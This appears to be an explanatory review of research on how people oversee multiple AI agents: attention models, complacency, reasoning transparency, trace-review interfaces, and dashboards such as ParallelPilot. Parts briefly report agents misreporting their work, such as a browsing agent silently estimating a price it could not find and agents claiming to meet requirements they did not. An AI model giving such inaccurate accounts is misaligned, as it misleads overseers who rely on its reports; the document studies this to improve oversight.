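Suppose the developer has four agents, one each for the documentation, the bug fix, the unreliable test and a change to the payment code. In the table, each row of the dashboard has a rating from 0 to 3 on every factor, and every weight is 1. The last column is expectancy multiplied by value and leaves out the other two factors.

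| Agent | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Score | Predicted share of looking | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation (blinking dot beside the editor) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 35% | 15% |
| Bug fix | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 25% | 20% |
| Unreliable test | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| Payment code (grey text on another monitor) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 20% | 45% |

The payment code gets less than half the attention it should, and the documentation gets more than twice what it should. If the designer stopped the documentation dot from blinking (salience 0) and moved the payment row beside the editor (effort 0), the predicted shares of attention would be 35% for the payment code and 20% for the documentation.

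These ratings are only illustrative, and real ones also involve judgement. *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (2023), which applies SEEV to the control screens of small drones, bases salience on an item's colour, size and type, and effort on how the operator's eye has to move. Analysts using its method can either add or multiply the factors, which can give different shares. The model also predicts only where people look, and a developer can look at the payment row without understanding what the agent is doing.

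Because of expectancy, developers look less often at rows they don't expect to change. When an agent crashes and produces no output, its row stops changing, so the developer has less reason to look at it just when something is wrong. A developer who relied on scanning the dashboard would be slow to notice the crash, which is one reason to add an alert for long silences.

*Intelligent support for Human Oversight* (2026) proposes a display that adapts to the operator. One person supervises four drones while a model uses the screen image to predict where that person is likely to look. The display highlights an item only when doing so would help. On an agent dashboard, the display could leave the payment row plain while the developer checks it regularly, and highlight it after they have looked only at the documentation for some time.

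### Reliable agents and complacency

Complacency is monitoring a system less closely than the situation warrants. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a flight simulation did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions. They had to catch any that the system missed. The share of malfunctions the system caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

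After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability were much worse at detecting its failures than people whose system's reliability varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures well in either case. They could evidently see the failures, so the other tasks must have drawn their attention away.

A coding agent that has worked well for a month resembles the constant system, and each additional agent gives the developer another task. The result suggests that people who test a dashboard with one agent for ten minutes may overestimate how well it works with four agents all afternoon. It does not mean that designers should occasionally make an agent less reliable to keep the developer alert, since the developer would then have more failures to catch.

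Checking a reliable agent less often can be sensible, because each check takes time, but the developer may not know how reliable the agent is. An agent that makes a serious mistake in one change out of 50 has about a 30% chance of getting through 60 changes without a serious mistake. After such a run, the developer could easily stop checking too soon.

### Showing an agent's reasoning

One possible remedy is to show operators why an agent recommends something, so they can spot a bad recommendation without redoing the agent's work. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, tested this in two experiments for the US Army Research Laboratory. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while an agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes. Some suggestions were wrong, and accepting them was a sign of complacency.

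In the first experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Access to the agent's reasoning reduced complacency. But additional information that made the situation ambiguous increased complacency, and participants performed worse and their trust was less well calibrated.

In the second experiment, participants received information about both the current route and the suggested one. Under this condition, access to the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, and differences between individuals seemed to matter more. Wright and colleagues suggest that more information about the task may offset some of the harm from a confusing explanation. This makes sense, because someone with information about both routes does not have to depend on the agent's account of them.

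A coding agent could create a similar ambiguity by saying it replaced a function because the old one was slow, then adding that its timing data were three days old. The developer would have to work out whether the age of the data undermined the explanation. With three other agents waiting, they might just accept the change.

In later experiments, fuller explanations have often led to better results. In the vehicle-choice experiment described earlier, the fuller display showed which environmental factors the adviser had considered and how it predicted they would affect each plan. Students decided faster and more accurately with this display, and reported more trust and a lower workload. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews and meta-analyses that similarly found that greater transparency can go with more accurate use of automation without slowing people down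 or adding to their workload.

Accuracy can improve without people catching more errors, though. The same paper describes two studies, by Tatasciore and co-workers, in which explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, mostly because they accepted more of the right advice. People also became more inclined to agree in general. In a 2021 study by Bhaskara and co-workers, greater transparency made people reject less of the wrong advice and become worse at distinguishing right advice from wrong.

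Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told participants how reliable the adviser would be before each block of trials. Fuller explanations helped participants reject wrong advice when reliability was low, but not when it was high. Participants may not have examined the explanations closely when they expected the adviser to be right. If so, explanations help least with an agent that operators expect to be reliable.

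### Finding errors in a long trace

The explanations in those experiments were short, but an AI agent's trace, the record of its steps and stated reasons, can run to many pages. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check such traces in Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

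In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing display, which listed every step and grouped the steps under summaries. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

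The second study compared three ways to summarise a finished task. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, the second was a written answer with statements linked to screenshots, and the third, called a specification, listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the output was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

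When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this mistake because it can show a sensible plan, such as "open the aquarium's website, find the prices, calculate the saving", without showing that the agent guessed one of the prices.

The researchers therefore built the third study around the specification. A green tick beside a requirement meant the agent had met it, a red cross meant the answer contradicted it, and a yellow question mark meant its status was unknown. Clicking an icon took the participant to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the old one. Half of the answers were wrong.

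| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per judgement | 233 s | 221 s |
| Time when people recognised a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when people missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People who recognised a wrong answer did so about 15% faster with the new interface, but they do not seem to have recognised more wrong answers. Going by the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report, participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old interface.

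The study was small, and of these differences, only the increase in confidence had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and it barely did. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. The increase in confidence is still worrying, because a developer who feels surer of a wrong answer has less reason to look at it again.

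The researchers acknowledge that the green ticks may have contributed. They based the ticks on the agent's own reasoning trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got one. An interface could show a yellow question mark until something other than the agent had checked the requirement, but people would then see far more question marks.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends organising an agent's actions by goals and sub-goals rather than by time, which would make it easier to find all the steps that led to the aquarium price. The display should probably also mark the price as an estimate, because a developer could open the right group of steps and still assume the agent had found the number on the website.

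### Charts and conversation

People can also question a system about its output instead of reading a display. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for a program that detects cyberattacks on drones. The 57 participants had experience with AI or machine learning but did not have to be drone operators. They reviewed 20 of the program's past verdicts, of which 14 were right and six wrong.

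One group saw only the verdicts. A second could open a dashboard of charts that showed, for example, which measurements had influenced each verdict and how a different value would change it. A third could ask questions of a language model, which answered in prose using the same kinds of evidence. The researchers recorded participants' decisions before and after they used the interface.

| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
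|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the program | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to a right verdict after starting wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a right answer when the program was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation improved accuracy, but participants would have scored 70% by accepting every verdict unread. Those with the conversational interface scored about the same, and those with the dashboard scored slightly higher. Explanations seem to have helped mainly by making people more likely to agree with a program that was usually right. When the program was wrong, people often gave up their own correct answers.

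Nguyen and colleagues think fluent prose may have made the advice easier to accept, while charts encouraged people to inspect the data. This is plausible, but their statistical tests compared all three groups together, so they do not show that the dashboard and the conversation differed from each other. Participants' ratings would not have revealed a problem, because average trust was 4.23 with the conversation and 4.20 with the dashboard, and participants rated the conversation as slightly more useful.

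In this experiment, the program was designed to give some wrong verdicts with high confidence and some right ones with low confidence, so that people could not use its stated confidence as a shortcut. Operators might do better with a tool whose confidence is well calibrated.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an interface should sometimes slow agreement, for example by making the operator find supporting evidence in a chart before acting on a verdict. A coding tool could ask the developer to open the test that supports an agent's claim before merging the change. A developer supervising four agents could do this for one change to payment code, but would probably resent doing it for every spelling correction.

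### ParallelPilot

Long and colleagues tested a dashboard with people who were running several coding agents at once. Their tool, ParallelPilot, has three parts:

- A planning screen analyses the developer's tickets (written descriptions of the work to do). It identifies tasks that depend on each other or change the same file, and suggests which agent should do what and in which order.
- A logger saves each agent's activity as a full record, a medium-length history and a one-line summary.
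- A dashboard arranges the tasks in columns for finished, current and upcoming work, and refreshes about every 2.5 seconds.

On the dashboard, a working agent has a blue "running" label. A language model checks the logs for long inactivity, errors and questions. When it finds one, the agent's card turns yellow, blinks and shows a one-line explanation of the problem. A finished task gets a green "completed" label, but stays out of the "Done" column until the developer confirms the result. The developer answers questions and inspects work in the agent's terminal, which is one click away.

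In August 2026, 16 developers from one company each worked on two software projects, one with ParallelPilot and one without. Nearly all were fairly new to running agents in parallel. They had 20 minutes per project to complete six tickets. Without ParallelPilot, they could still open several sessions of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, ask it to help with planning and keep notes. The researchers varied which condition came first and which project was paired with each condition.

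| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed (of 6) | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Had a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
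| Felt in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Succeeded in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Trusted the output | 4.50 | 4.69 |

The last six rows are average ratings from 1 to 7. Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot and ran about one more agent at their peak. These differences were statistically significant, as were those in tracking effort and awareness, but the differences in control, redirection and trust were not. A study of 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement, but the sense of control rose by less than 0.4 points, compared with about 2.6 for awareness.

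Long and colleagues explain this by distinguishing between knowing when to intervene and knowing how. A yellow card shows that an agent has a question, but the developer may need to know what the agent has already tried to answer it. When working without ParallelPilot, some participants refreshed this knowledge each time they switched sessions, but with it they read the summary and moved on. One described "a tendency to just keep going forward" and asked fewer follow-up questions. When the researchers asked which condition made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

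It is unclear how much the dashboard itself sped up the work. The developers who completed every ticket in both conditions saved an average of 3.44 minutes with ParallelPilot. They saved 1.27 of those minutes before launching their first agent, when the dashboard had no work to show. The plan may also have saved time later by keeping agents from editing the same file. However, six of the eight developers who started with ParallelPilot said they applied what they had learned when they later worked without it, so the measured benefit may be too small.

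The 63% gain in speed also excludes code review. Participants did not have to review or merge the code, and the researchers checked only that each completed ticket corresponded to a change the agents had made. At the average rates in the table, a ticket took about 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and 2.2 minutes with it. If every ticket also needed a ten-minute review, the totals would be 13.7 and 12.2 minutes, and the gain would shrink to about 12%.

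### Returning to an agent after time away

Short experiments reveal little about what happens when a developer comes back after a weekend. *Project Progress Desk* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for this situation that fits about three dozen projects on a laptop screen. Each project has a checklist, and each item counts for a certain share of the project. When an agent finishes something, it submits a short receipt with supporting files. If a set of experiments makes up 30% of a project and a receipt raises the number of completed runs from 17 to 23 out of 30, the progress bar rises six percentage points.

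The dark part of the progress bar shows progress supported by receipts, and a lighter part shows earlier estimates. The dashboard checks that the files belong to the project and have not changed, but these checks do not establish that the results are right.

A weighted bar can show that a project is far from finished even when all its component checks have passed. One hardware project by Ye and colleagues had passed all 30 of its component checks, but its bar stood at 25% because the parts did not yet work together and a storage problem had blocked further testing. However, the percentage is only as accurate as the checklist, which a coding agent also drafts. About 30 members of the researchers' laboratory use the dashboard. The researchers plan to compare it with an ordinary project table, but so far the evidence is their own experience.

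Jin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Calm Agent*, also start from the idea that a task may run for hours while the user looks at it for only a few seconds at a time. They propose three ways for the user to return to it:

- Delegate: the user describes a new or revised goal in words.
- Adjust: the user changes something with an existing control, such as a pause button.
- Check: the user looks at the current state without giving an instruction.

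All three use one stored record of the task's goal, limits, current state, available actions and history, so the user does not have to reread a conversation. A control should mean the same thing on every visit. If the agent cannot determine the current state, the display should show that.

The Orvlet prototype shows each task as a small label at the edge of the screen. The label fades after three seconds if the task needs no attention. A question from the agent also appears at the edge, without taking over the keyboard, and stays until the user reads or dismisses it. In SEEV terms, the design reduces the effort of checking and the salience of tasks that can wait.

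Jin and colleagues illustrate the design with tasks such as playing music, showing the time in two cities and comparing share prices. They list a design framework, a prototype and an analysis of open problems as their contributions. They list no user study, so it is unknown whether people return to their main work faster with Orvlet, or whether they overlook requests from faded labels.

The examples are also easier to supervise than code, because a user can hear whether the music is playing, but a developer cannot tell from a small label whether the payment code is correct. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that grouping requests from several tasks can delay an urgent one, as can happen with grouped hospital alerts.
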